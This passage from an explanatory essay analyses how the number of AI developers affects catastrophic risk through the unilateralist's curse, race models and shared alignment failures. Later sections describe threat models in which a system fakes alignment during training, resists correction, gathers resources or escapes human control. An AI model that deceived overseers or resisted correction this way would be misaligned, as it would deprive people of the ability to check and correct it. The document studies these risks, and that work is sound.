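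The calculation assumes that the shared error is as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. If all five agents overestimated the action's value by 0.5 and their remaining errors were independent, at least one would act 84% of the time, and a majority would approve 17% of the time. Davis (2020), in a discussion of *The Heckler's Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist's Curse*, called this a different and harder problem than the curse, because people who listen to their peers will only hear their own bias repeated. If the whole industry were too confident in its safety tests, a vote among developers would not help much, but outsiders with different methods and different reasons for caution might.

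### How well the model fits AI deployment

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the value of the action is the same whoever takes it. Developers of general AI may not see it that way, because each may believe that its own system is the safest. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers who can each deploy first or let the other do so. If a developer thinks that its own system is safe with probability π_self and its rival's with probability π_rival, going first has an extra value of

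D × (π_self − π_rival)

where D is the cost of a catastrophe. Tan calls this the saviour premium. For illustration, let D be 1,000 and let the developer put its own chance of success at 90% and its rival's at 80%. The premium is then 100. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the premium would be 1,000, so a developer that fears AI more has a stronger reason to hurry. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

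The premium exists only if the rival would otherwise deploy. In the example, the expected loss from a catastrophe is 100 if the developer goes first and 200 if the rival does, but zero if neither deploys. Tan leaves out the last case because the model starts with a race under way. Two developers also can't each be safer than the other. If many developers compare themselves with their rivals, the curse applies to their judgements of their own safety, because the one that most overestimates its safety has the strongest reason to go first.

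In 1939, for example, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He resolved to tell nobody, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out he changed his mind, since Germany was probably working on a bomb, and told his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit this disclosure with setting off the British bomb project. Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively and overestimated the German threat, which was his reason for sharing the idea.

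The model also assumes that nobody gains privately from acting. AI companies do gain, which is central to the view that competition makes every developer less careful. This gives each company another reason to deploy, so p would be higher than honest error alone would make it. Disagreement about values is a bigger problem for the model, because if two developers want different futures, there is no single V* for them to misjudge, and the model cannot show that either acts too often.

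Another difference is that everyone in the model decides at once. A real developer can see that its rivals have not deployed a comparable system, but it may not know whether they judged their systems unsafe or have not finished them. Only the first is a reason to hold back, so a developer that wants to allow for the curse needs to know how far along its rivals are, which companies usually try to keep secret.

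### The case for acting alone

Armstrong accepted the argument of Bostrom and colleagues but thought that society often has the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to later stages of testing, even if many competitors have seen the same molecule and moved on, because those stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Markets likewise rely on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Most of these ideas are worthless, but the few that succeed make up for the rest.

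Armstrong thinks the curse deserves attention where such safeguards are missing, as with small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He wrote in 2016 that future AI would combine all three. He was more concerned about large technology companies than small ones, because a large company can bring a product to a huge number of people before regulators respond. This is nearly the opposite of the worry about thousands of small developers, but his reasoning holds only while small developers' systems are too weak to do great damage.

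*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* (Hornbein, 2020) goes much further. It lists people who did great good by acting against prevailing opinion, such as Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. Hornbein argues that conformity, loyalty, punishment and the difficulty of improving anything already hold people back, so a general principle of conformity would slow progress further. Hornbein also argues that where caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger and well-meaning unilateralists are a minor factor.

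Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, or that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that ordinary human conformity may still offset the curse, in which case adding a deliberate principle of conformity would overcorrect. Participants in experiments by Lewis and colleagues still acted too often, which counts against this as a general rule, but the experiments did show a partial offset in small groups with high stakes.

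The 2013 version offers luck as another explanation. Separate gambles over several centuries would be unlikely to keep succeeding by chance, but if their outcomes were linked, they may have amounted to a single bet on science and innovation that humanity happened to win. Winning once would be weak evidence that humanity would win the next bet.

Readers of Hornbein's essay disagreed about whether AI is a special case. One argued that if the inventor of the machine gun had not built it, someone else would have done so slightly later, whereas some inventions now could end human history or make it secure. Another replied that people in every age could have said the same about their own inventions. Whether general AI is a special case depends on whether a failure could be irreversible. If Semmelweis had been wrong about handwashing, other doctors could have gone back to their old habits, but a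 developer that wrongly deployed a system capable of escaping human control might leave nobody able to reverse the decision.

Another reader proposed the compromise "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." People should form their own views without pressure to agree, because agreement among independent thinkers is strong evidence, and then consult many views before taking an important action. The reader also warned that the number of people who agree can be misleading. If most of them take their opinion from one guru, their agreement is worth little more than the guru's opinion. This is another example of shared error, and it suggests that a developer should look for reviewers who don't rely on the same sources and reasoning as it did.

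### When anyone can block

Bostrom and colleagues show that responding to the curse by requiring everyone's consent creates the same problem in reverse. If any one of five agents can veto an action with a value of +1, at least one will wrongly veto it 58% of the time. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Davis made the same point about online forums, where a single reviewer who can censor a post is as much a unilateralist as an author who publishes against everyone's advice.

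A vote among the reviewers avoids both problems, as one of Davis's readers noted. The share of votes needed for approval can also be set according to which mistake would be worse. The table assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, and compares a harmful system (value −1) with an equally beneficial one (value +1).

| Approval needed from | Harmful system deployed | Beneficial system blocked |
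|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 58% | 0.01% |
| 3 of 5 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3% | 18% |
| All 5 | 0.01% | 58% |

If both mistakes were equally bad, a simple majority would be best. Someone who thinks reviewers could reconsider a blocked system later, but nobody could undo a catastrophe, should prefer four of five or even unanimity. But delay also has downsides, including the loss of whatever good the system would have done in the meantime.

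A veto is also less effective if people can get around it. Another of Davis's readers observed that when one country blocks a Security Council resolution, a coalition can often go ahead without it. A developer that failed to get approval in one country might likewise deploy in another, and the most optimistic government would again make the decision.

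## The view that competition makes every developer less careful

The formula for aggregate risk treats p, the risk from each developer, as a fixed number. People who worry about an AI race think that p rises with the number of developers, because a developer with more rivals has more reason to give up safety for speed. Suppose that ten developers would each have a risk of 1% if they ignored one another, and that competition raises this to 3%. The aggregate risk would then rise from 9.6% to 26%.

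A company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Governments face a similar choice when they think other countries are skipping precautions. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men as evidence that companies would slow down only if their rivals did.

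Such remarks suggest the pressure is real, but they do not show how it changes with the number of competitors. The main attempts to work that out are mathematical models, and their results differ on whether more competitors always make things worse.

### A race that only one developer can win

Much of the later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n developers compete to build the first general AI. Each developer's capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and μ. Each developer then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score finishes first.

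Only the winner's system affects the outcome. It succeeds with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. A developer values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. This e is not the 2.718 in the hazard formula. If e is 0, the developer does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe.

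The maximum, μ, measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. If μ is 0.5, a developer that drops all its precautions beats any rival that keeps all of its own. If μ is 8, dropping every precaution makes up for only an eighth of the largest possible difference in capability.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. They begin with the case where developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the real situation in AI research at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard general AI would be to build.

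Suppose that every developer has chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it an expected value of s, while losing to an equally safe rival gives it s × (1 − e), so winning is worth an extra s × e. The expected gain is therefore ε × s × e / μ.

- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of causing a catastrophe. The expected loss is therefore ε/n.

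In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives s = μ/(en). The aggregate risk is

P = 1 − μ/(en)

when μ is below en. When μ is en or more, every developer takes complete precautions and P is zero.

With e = 1 and μ = 1, P is 50% for two developers and 80% for five. These and all the model's other numbers are illustrations, because nobody has measured e or μ for real developers.

Each additional developer makes the others less likely to win. A developer's carelessness can cause a catastrophe only if that developer wins, so the expected harm from its own carelessness falls, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. Since only one developer ever deploys a system, P rises only because p does, and with a fixed p, five developers in this race would be no more dangerous than two.

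The increase can also start suddenly. With e = 1 and μ = 5, all developers take complete precautions when there are five or fewer of them. A sixth raises the risk from zero to 17%, and with ten developers it is 50%. Good behavior by a few competitors would therefore be weak evidence of how they would behave if several more joined them.

Halving enmity lowers the risk as much as halving the number of developers, because P depends on e and n only through their product. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model to study one way to reduce enmity, in which developers promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. The winner then keeps less, so developers mind losing less. Suppose developers with an enmity of 1 pledge half their profits and mind the donations 40% as much as they would mind a catastrophe.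 By the paper's formula, the pledge lowers their effective enmity to 0.625. With μ = 1, the risk then falls from 50% to 20% for two developers, but only from 80% to 68% for five. The promise also has to be credible, and a company that won such a race might be powerful enough to break it.

### What developers know about one another

A developer that knows its own capability, but not its rivals', can adjust its precautions to its strength. A weak developer cuts corners to stay in the race, while a strong one can afford to be careful. In equilibrium, a developer with capability c chooses s = c/k, where k = e(n − 1) + 1, or complete safety if c is k or more. The most capable developer always wins, so P is the average of 1 − s over the winner's possible capabilities:

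P = 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) when μ is below k

P = (k/μ)^n / (n + 1) when μ is k or more

If developers know everyone's capability, only the gap Δ between the two strongest matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, and that is then its chance of success. If it stays behind, it gets s × (1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can be no safer than Δ/e without inviting a challenge. The average gap is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as more developers join. This gives

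P = 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is e or less

and a further term, (μ − e)^(n + 1) / (e(n + 1)μ^n), is added when μ is greater than e.

The table applies these formulas to three illustrative cases.

| Enmity and importance of capability | Developers | They know no capabilities | They know only their own | They know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
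| e = 1, μ = 3 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| e = 1, μ = 3 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 8 | 2 | 0% | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 8 | 5 | 0% | 0.1% | 14.4% |

Adding developers usually raises the risk, but not always. When e = 0.5, μ = 8 and developers know only their own capability, the risk falls from 1.2% with two developers to 0.1% with five.

Each developer becomes more willing to cut corners as the number of developers grows. Developers cut corners only if their capability is below a threshold, which is 1.5 with two developers and 3 with five. But the most capable developer wins, so the winner can be careless only if every developer is below the threshold. The probability of that falls from about 3.5% with two developers to 0.7% with five, because a larger field is more likely to include at least one developer strong enough to win safely.

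The exception gives little reason to welcome more competitors. With e = 0.5, five developers are safer than two only when μ is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5%. The exception also disappears if developers find out how strong their rivals are, because five are then more than twice as dangerous as two. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that mergers would usually help, and that splitting developers up would help only in very specific situations. Even then, the separated groups would somehow have to forget how capable the others were.

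### When the stronger developer can still lose

Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that information about capability is dangerous. In their model, the risk is always lowest when developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and if enmity is high, it is usually highest when they know everyone's. This result depends on the assumption that the developer with the highest score always wins, however small the lead.

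*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption in a model of two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. A higher score makes a state more likely to win, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, measures how much more likely. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and over 99% when m is 50. The original model is the limit in which m is infinite.

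More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because small cuts in safety then give a larger advantage. Information can raise or lower the risk. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that discover they are close cut their precautions drastically. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. Below that, luck matters enough that close rivals gain little from cutting corners and go back to being careful. States that know only their own capability change their behaviour less, because the weaker ones don't know how far behind they are.

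A decisiveness of 6 is still fairly high, since a state that dropped all its precautions would beat an equally capable and completely safe rival 99.8% of the time. So publishing information about AI developers' progress might make a race safer if research is unpredictable, but could make it more dangerous if building general AI mainly requires scaling up known methods.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built its own rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. This supports the idea that secrecy can drive a race when one side is really far behind. But the United States had built more than 1,000 by 1965, so better information did not stop the race. The example is also about how fast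 the two sides armed, which is only indirect evidence of how many precautions they dropped.

### When a losing system can also cause a catastrophe

In reality, a developer that loses the race may still have a dangerous system. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version of the model in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. For two developers who do not know their capabilities, in a fully decisive race with e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 50% if only the winner's safety counts and 75% if both count equally. The risk is higher in the second case because each developer takes fewer precautions, since its precautions provide only half of the overall safety but slow it down just as much.

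In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) also assumes that any developer's system could cause a catastrophe, but finds that two competitors create more risk than five. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful in a contest for a prize, but loosening them past a level that nobody knows in advance causes a catastrophe for everyone. The least restricted system therefore determines the risk.

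In Polborn's numerical example, the prize is worth a tenth as much as the loss from a catastrophe. The risk depends on the number of developers and on α, which measures how much a more powerful technology helps in the contest.

| Developers | Risk when α = 3 | Risk when α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A single developer would be safer than two because it would have no competitor to beat. Beyond two, each additional developer makes it less likely that slightly looser restrictions will decide who wins. But a developer that loosens its restrictions still has almost as much to lose, because a catastrophe would be just as fatal to it however many competitors it has. The model of Armstrong and colleagues differs mainly in that a developer expects its own carelessness to do no harm if it loses the race.

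Polborn's result describes only the safest equilibrium. There is always another in which everyone drops all restrictions, because a developer that was careful alone would give up the prize without making the world any safer. The developer that most wants to win sets the level of risk for everyone. If two developers that each valued the prize at 0.1 gained three rivals, one of which valued it at 0.3, the risk with α = 3 would rise from 6.7% to 12%.

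The dangerous level is also the same for every developer, so five equally bold developers are no more likely to cross it than one. If their failures were independent, the formula for aggregate risk would give about 13% for two developers at 6.7% each and 21% for five at 4.5% each. The comparison is rough because developers might choose differently if they knew their failures were independent. But it suggests that the extra restraint in Polborn's example would then be too small to offset the risk from the extra developers.

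### Splitting the same resources among more companies

A new company may bring new money and computing power into the industry, or it may take a share of what is already there. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study the second case in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Companies in their model split scarce resources between speed, which improves their chance of building general AI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays them. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of it into speed, so general AI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

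Suppose an industry has 100 units of computing power. A single company might devote 30 units to speed and 70 to safety. Five companies with 20 units each might devote 12 to speed and 8 to safety. The total used for speed would double to 60, and the winner would have done 8 units of safety work instead of 70. Some of that drop comes from the split itself, since a company with 20 units could not use more than 20 on safety. Companies could recover part of the loss by sharing their safety research, but they would still have a stronger reason to put their own resources into speed.

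*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also finds that each company races harder when there are more of them, if the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on their number.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can expect to benefit from building general AI only below a critical market size. Above that size, the expected value is negative, but companies race anyway. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, reports Dziuda's explanation that a company would suffer from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

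Suppose that success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the losers, that a catastrophe costs every company 1,000, and that whoever wins has a 20% chance of causing one. The winner can expect 80 − 200 = −120, so every company would be better off if nobody built general AI. But a company that lets a rival win can expect −200, so each still prefers to win. With these payoffs, the winner's expected value turns negative once the probability of a catastrophe passes about 9%. If each added company makes a catastrophe more likely, the probability will pass that level once there are enough companies.

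The argument helps explain why company leaders can both warn about AI and invest billions in it. This behavior does not prove that they expect to lose by building AI, since a leader who thinks the danger is real but small could act the same way. Tan likewise finds that competition can force companies to deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect a loss. Well-designed legal liability can restrain them, because a company deciding whether to deploy knows that a failure might leave people alive to sue it.

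### Mergers, subsidies and a cautious public project

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each company more resources always brings general AI sooner on average. Below the critical size, it also makes general AI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but above that size it makes a catastrophe more likely.

Below the critical size, companies have success worth protecting, and extra resources let them do more safety work without falling behind. Above it, companies compete mainly to stop a rival from winning, so they presumably put more of any extra resources into speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry with many companies safer and one with few companies more dangerous.

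Mergers reduce the risk in this model because they undo the splitting of resources. If they bring the industry below the critical size, subsidies can reduce the risk further. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda suggests policies that limit the number of competitors and then give the remaining ones enough support to pursue both safety and capability. However, the support would also bring general AI sooner, leaving governments less time to prepare. A government would also need to know whether its industry was above or below the critical size, which it would have to estimate from the companies' private expectations.

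Adding a developer can also help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety ahead of speed can sometimes improve the outcome, partly by making private companies more cautious. In the example above, suppose a public project would have only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A private company could then expect −20 if the project won and −120 if the company itself won, so it would no longer have any reason to beat the project, although it might still want to beat other private companies.

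A public project would help only if it were cautious and had a realistic chance of winning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important. A public project set up to beat another country would be one more competitor. Even a careful project could do harm if it drew researchers and computing power away from private companies, and those companies responded by cutting safety work first.

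### What happens after the first success

The largest omission from the model of Armstrong and colleagues is what happens after one developer builds general AI. As Polborn points out, they assume that all the others then stop. If the others carried on, the risk could be much higher. In the earlier case with e = 1, μ = 5 and six developers, the winner has a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all six eventually deployed systems with the same level of safety, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 67%.

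That figure is only a rough guide, since developers who expected others to follow might take more precautions if they no longer needed to hurry, and newcomers with fewer resources might take fewer. The first general AI might also be able to stop later ones from being built, in which case the original assumption would be reasonable. The model gives no way of deciding between these possibilities.

The developers in the model also know exactly how much risk they are taking, whereas real developers must estimate it. Racing would then make the unilateralist's curse worse, because developers who underestimate the danger would take fewer precautions and tend to finish first. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, the model's developers also choose a safety level only once, so they cannot respond to what their rivals do.

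*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies over two periods, with later entry and learning. Each company can deploy its system immediately or spend the first period testing it. Deploying first brings a larger market share and reveals whether the system is safe, and a company can withdraw an unsafe system before the second period.

Competition can then cause either of two mistakes. The companies may deploy too early to avoid losing the market, sometimes only because each expects the other to do so. Or each may wait, hoping to learn from the other's experience, even when they would earn more in total if both deployed. For a given advantage from going first, the companies deploy too early when the systems are fairly likely to be safe and wait too long when they are riskier. When the risk is high enough, neither company deploys in the first period, whether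 or not they compete.

This is more hopeful than a race that always ends in carelessness, but it depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe system, which may be impossible if the system has escaped human control. Choi and colleagues' model also gives a reason to worry about companies that build their systems in similar ways, because the similarity makes a race to deploy more likely. If one system is safe, the other is then more likely to be safe too, so a company that waits is more likely to find a successful rival already established in the market.

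## The view that developers fail together

Companies that build their systems in similar ways may all succeed or all fail. Some researchers think this matters more than most of the differences between developers. In their view, the difficulty of aligning general AI is a fact about the world that nobody knows yet. If alignment is easy, nearly every developer will manage it, but if it is too hard for the methods they all use, nearly all of them will fail, and the number of developers will make little difference.

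Pessimists who hold this view expect current methods to fail no matter who uses them, so they think the first developer to build a powerful enough system creates nearly all the risk. More hopeful researchers think one good method could make everyone safe.

### Why developers might share a flaw

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal document at Anthropic, uses a scale of difficulty drawn up by the researcher Chris Olah. At the easy end, aligning AI is trivial or about as hard as inventing the steam engine. Further along, it is as hard as the Apollo programme, and beyond that as hard as settling whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science. The author thinks current models are fairly well aligned, but that little evidence so far rules out alignment being as hard as Apollo.

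In early 2024 the author had put probabilities on three ways that training could go catastrophically wrong:

- Training a large model to predict text could by itself make it misaligned (5–10%, which the essay lowers to 1–5%).

- Rewarding the model for good answers could bring out a misaligned character that it had learned to imitate (10–15%).

- Rewarding it for results in long real-world tasks, such as running a company, could produce a system that seeks resources and power (20–25%).

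Any developer that trains its systems in these ways faces the same dangers. If the three problems were unrelated and each affected either every developer or none, the combined risk would be between 29% and 39%, however many developers there were.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's answers and the developer trains it to give answers they would rate highly. Another uses an AI to do the rating, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger system. Dung and Mai judged that the same five conditions could make all three fail. For example, a system might learn early in training to pretend to be aligned,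 or its good behaviour might not carry over to new situations.

Other techniques avoid most of these weaknesses but sacrifice capability. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. It would probably be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, and Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would accept that. Competition may therefore push developers towards the same techniques, those that sacrifice little capability, and so towards the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai based their comparison of the techniques on theoretical argument and call it highly uncertain.

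Developers also have reason to copy one another. A failed training run can waste a lot of money, so the safest commercial choice is often a training recipe that has already worked. But developers who share a recipe still use different data and train for different tasks, so their systems need not all fail in the same way.

### Calculating a shared risk

Suppose that every developer has the same per-developer risk p, but nobody knows what it is. If p were known, the probability that none of n developers fails would be (1 − p)^n, as in the simplest model. Since p is unknown, one has to average this over the possible values of p, giving more weight to the likelier ones. With E standing for that average, the aggregate risk is

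P = 1 − E[(1 − p)^n]

For two developers, this works out as

P = 1 − (1 − m)² − Var(p)

where m is the mean of p and Var(p) is its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Without the last term, this would be the formula for independent failures, so uncertainty about a shared p lowers P by exactly the variance. With more developers the formula is longer, but P is still lower than the independent figure. The reason is that (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p, meaning that its graph curves upwards, and the average of a convex function is never less than its value at the average. Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality.

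The average number of failures is n × m whether or not developers share the risk. With ten developers and a mean p of 10%, that average is one. If failures are independent, the probability of at least one, P, is 65%. If the risk is fully shared, there is a 10% chance that p is 100% and a 90% chance that it is zero. Either all ten developers fail or none do, so P is only 10%.

Reality is probably somewhere in between, because a developer could still make a mistake of its own if alignment turned out to be easy. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* accepts that this could happen, though its author does not expect it to. Suppose there is a 10% chance that p is 91%, and that otherwise p is 1%. The mean is still 10%, and the formula becomes

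P = 1 − (0.1 × 0.09^n + 0.9 × 0.99^n)

This gives 19% for ten developers and 67% for a hundred.

The growth in risk is easier to follow if the developers deploy their systems one at a time. The first has a 10% risk of failing. If it succeeds, alignment is probably easy, and the second developer's risk falls to 1.9%. If it fails, the second developer's risk rises to 83%. After a few successes, each new developer's risk is close to 1%, but it never falls below that, so a hundred developers are dangerous even if alignment is easy.

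A beta distribution allows p to take any value between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). If the first k developers have all been safe, the probability that the next one fails is a/(a + b + k). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the mean is again 10%. There is about a 62% chance that p is below 1% and an 8% chance that it is above 50%. The aggregate risk is

P = 1 − (0.9/1) × (1.9/2) × (2.9/3) × … × ((n − 0.1)/n)

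The first developer has a 10% risk of failing. If no earlier developer has failed, the second has a 5% risk and the tenth a 1% risk. The probability P that at least one developer fails is 26% for ten developers and about 41% for a hundred.

The table compares the four cases. The mean of p is 10% in all of them, and all the numbers are illustrations.

| Developers | Independent failures | p is 91% or 1% | Beta distribution | Fully shared |
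|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 19% | 26% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 67% | 41% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 53% | 10% |

Shared causes therefore delay the growth of P but usually don't stop it. As n increases, P approaches the probability that p is greater than zero. This limit is below 100% only if there is some chance that developers face no risk at all. The delay can still be very long. With the beta distribution, P would not reach 90% until there were about five billion developers.

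With many developers, the risk of a catastrophe depends mostly on the probability that p is extremely small, and nobody has data on that. Two people could therefore agree that the first developer has a 10% risk and still disagree widely about the risk from a hundred developers.

The calculation also assumes that the shared risk, p, arises only once. Dung and Mai point out that a technique may work up to some level of capability and fail beyond it, so each new generation of AI could bring a new shared risk. If five generations each had an independent 10% chance of a flaw that affected every developer, the total risk would be 41%, however many developers there were.

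### The same problem in software

The mathematics comes from an older problem in engineering. To make critical software, such as an aircraft's control software, more reliable, several teams can each write their own version of a program, and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a report for NASA, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why the versions would probably not fail independently, even if the teams never spoke to each other. Engineers had been tempted to assume that the versions would fail independently, as hardware components often do.

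Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Eckhardt and Lee defined θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on input x. For an input chosen at random, the probability that two versions both fail is the average of θ², which equals the variance of θ plus the square of its mean. Even if the failure rate is low, the failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard.

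They illustrated this with two coins that are always tossed together under one of two equally likely conditions. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under the first condition and a 60% chance under the second, so each lands tails half the time overall. Because the coins share a condition, both land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent.

In a larger example, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of versions to fail. The average failure rate is about one in 5,000. A majority vote among five versions would reduce this rate more than 100,000-fold if failures were independent, but in the example it reduces it only about 100-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee chose these figures for illustration because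 they had no measurements of how difficulty varied.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* considers a trade-off in debugging several versions of a program. Testing makes each version more reliable, but it may also make the versions more alike. A safety test that every AI developer used could have the same two effects on their systems.

For general AI, the developers correspond to the software teams, and the unknown difficulty of alignment to the input. However, a program runs on many inputs, so easy and hard ones average out over time, whereas the world may face only one level of alignment difficulty. As with developers' shared misjudgements, a common cause of failure makes a majority vote among programs less reliable but lowers P for AI developers.

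### When the first builder brings nearly all the risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) write in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if any group builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Lawfare).

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that developers cannot choose an AI system's goals or check what they are, because they train it by rewarding behaviour they can observe. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food that now leads them to eat junk food. MIRI also argues that a capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction and gain resources, since both would help it achieve those goals. It adds that no safe test can show how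 a system would behave once it could really seize power, so developers would have to succeed the first time they built one that could.

This argument applies no matter who the developer is. MIRI rejects the idea that the "right" people should build superintelligence before the "wrong" people do. Its research leaders put the probability of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

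Suppose the first developer has a 95% risk of causing a catastrophe. All later developers together can add at most five percentage points to the total risk, whether or not their failures are independent. Cutting the number of developers from a hundred to two would therefore barely reduce the risk if those two went ahead. For this reason, MIRI wants a worldwide halt rather than a smaller or more careful industry.

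The number of developers still matters for enforcing a halt. If each of 20 developers independently had a 5% chance of breaking a ban and building superintelligence, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%, and the chance of a catastrophe would be about 61%. With two developers, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 9%. A pessimist can therefore have a strong reason to want few developers, even if they think the second one to build superintelligence adds almost no risk.

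Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect greater care to save the leading companies. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the book's website, calls even the more cautious companies reckless. It adds that an AI company would almost inevitably fail at the job even if current methods could work. The second claim concerns the companies' competence, so it could in principle become false through better management, without any scientific advance.

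One reply is that the claim about current techniques is too strong. *The IABIED statement is not literally true* describes how developers might, without fundamentally new techniques, build language models about as capable as a smart person. Trial and error might keep these models about as well aligned as today's, and several copies could check each other's actions. This is a plausible exception for AI at roughly human level, but it answers the argument about superintelligence only if such models can help people align much more capable ones.

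How much a safe release should lower estimates of p depends on how well the behaviour of weaker systems predicts that of stronger ones. In the example where p is either 91% or 1%, one success was strong evidence that alignment was easy, but only because the first developer's system was as hard to align as everyone else's. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Jan Leike said that alignment work was still "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. If Leike is right, even a long series of safe releases should lower estimates of p only a little. A system that pretended to be aligned would also look like a success until it acted on its real goals.

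People who are less certain than MIRI can still find that the number of developers matters a lot. Suppose there is a 60% chance that alignment is easy and p is 0.1%, a 30% chance that it is moderately hard and p is 30%, and a 10% chance that it is nearly impossible and p is 99%. The overall risk is then 19% with one developer and 40% with ten. Almost all of the increase comes from the moderately hard case, because ten developers would almost certainly be safe if alignment were easy, and even one would almost certainly fail if it were nearly impossible. Differences in care between developers also matter most in the moderately hard case.

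### When one good method makes everyone safe

Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, drew a more hopeful lesson from the growing number of developers near the frontier. For many risks, he said, "we're only as safe as the least safe model." Without international regulation, he said, researchers should therefore aim for safety techniques so useful that every developer wants them. His example was RLHF, which no law requires but developers use because their models would be worse without it.

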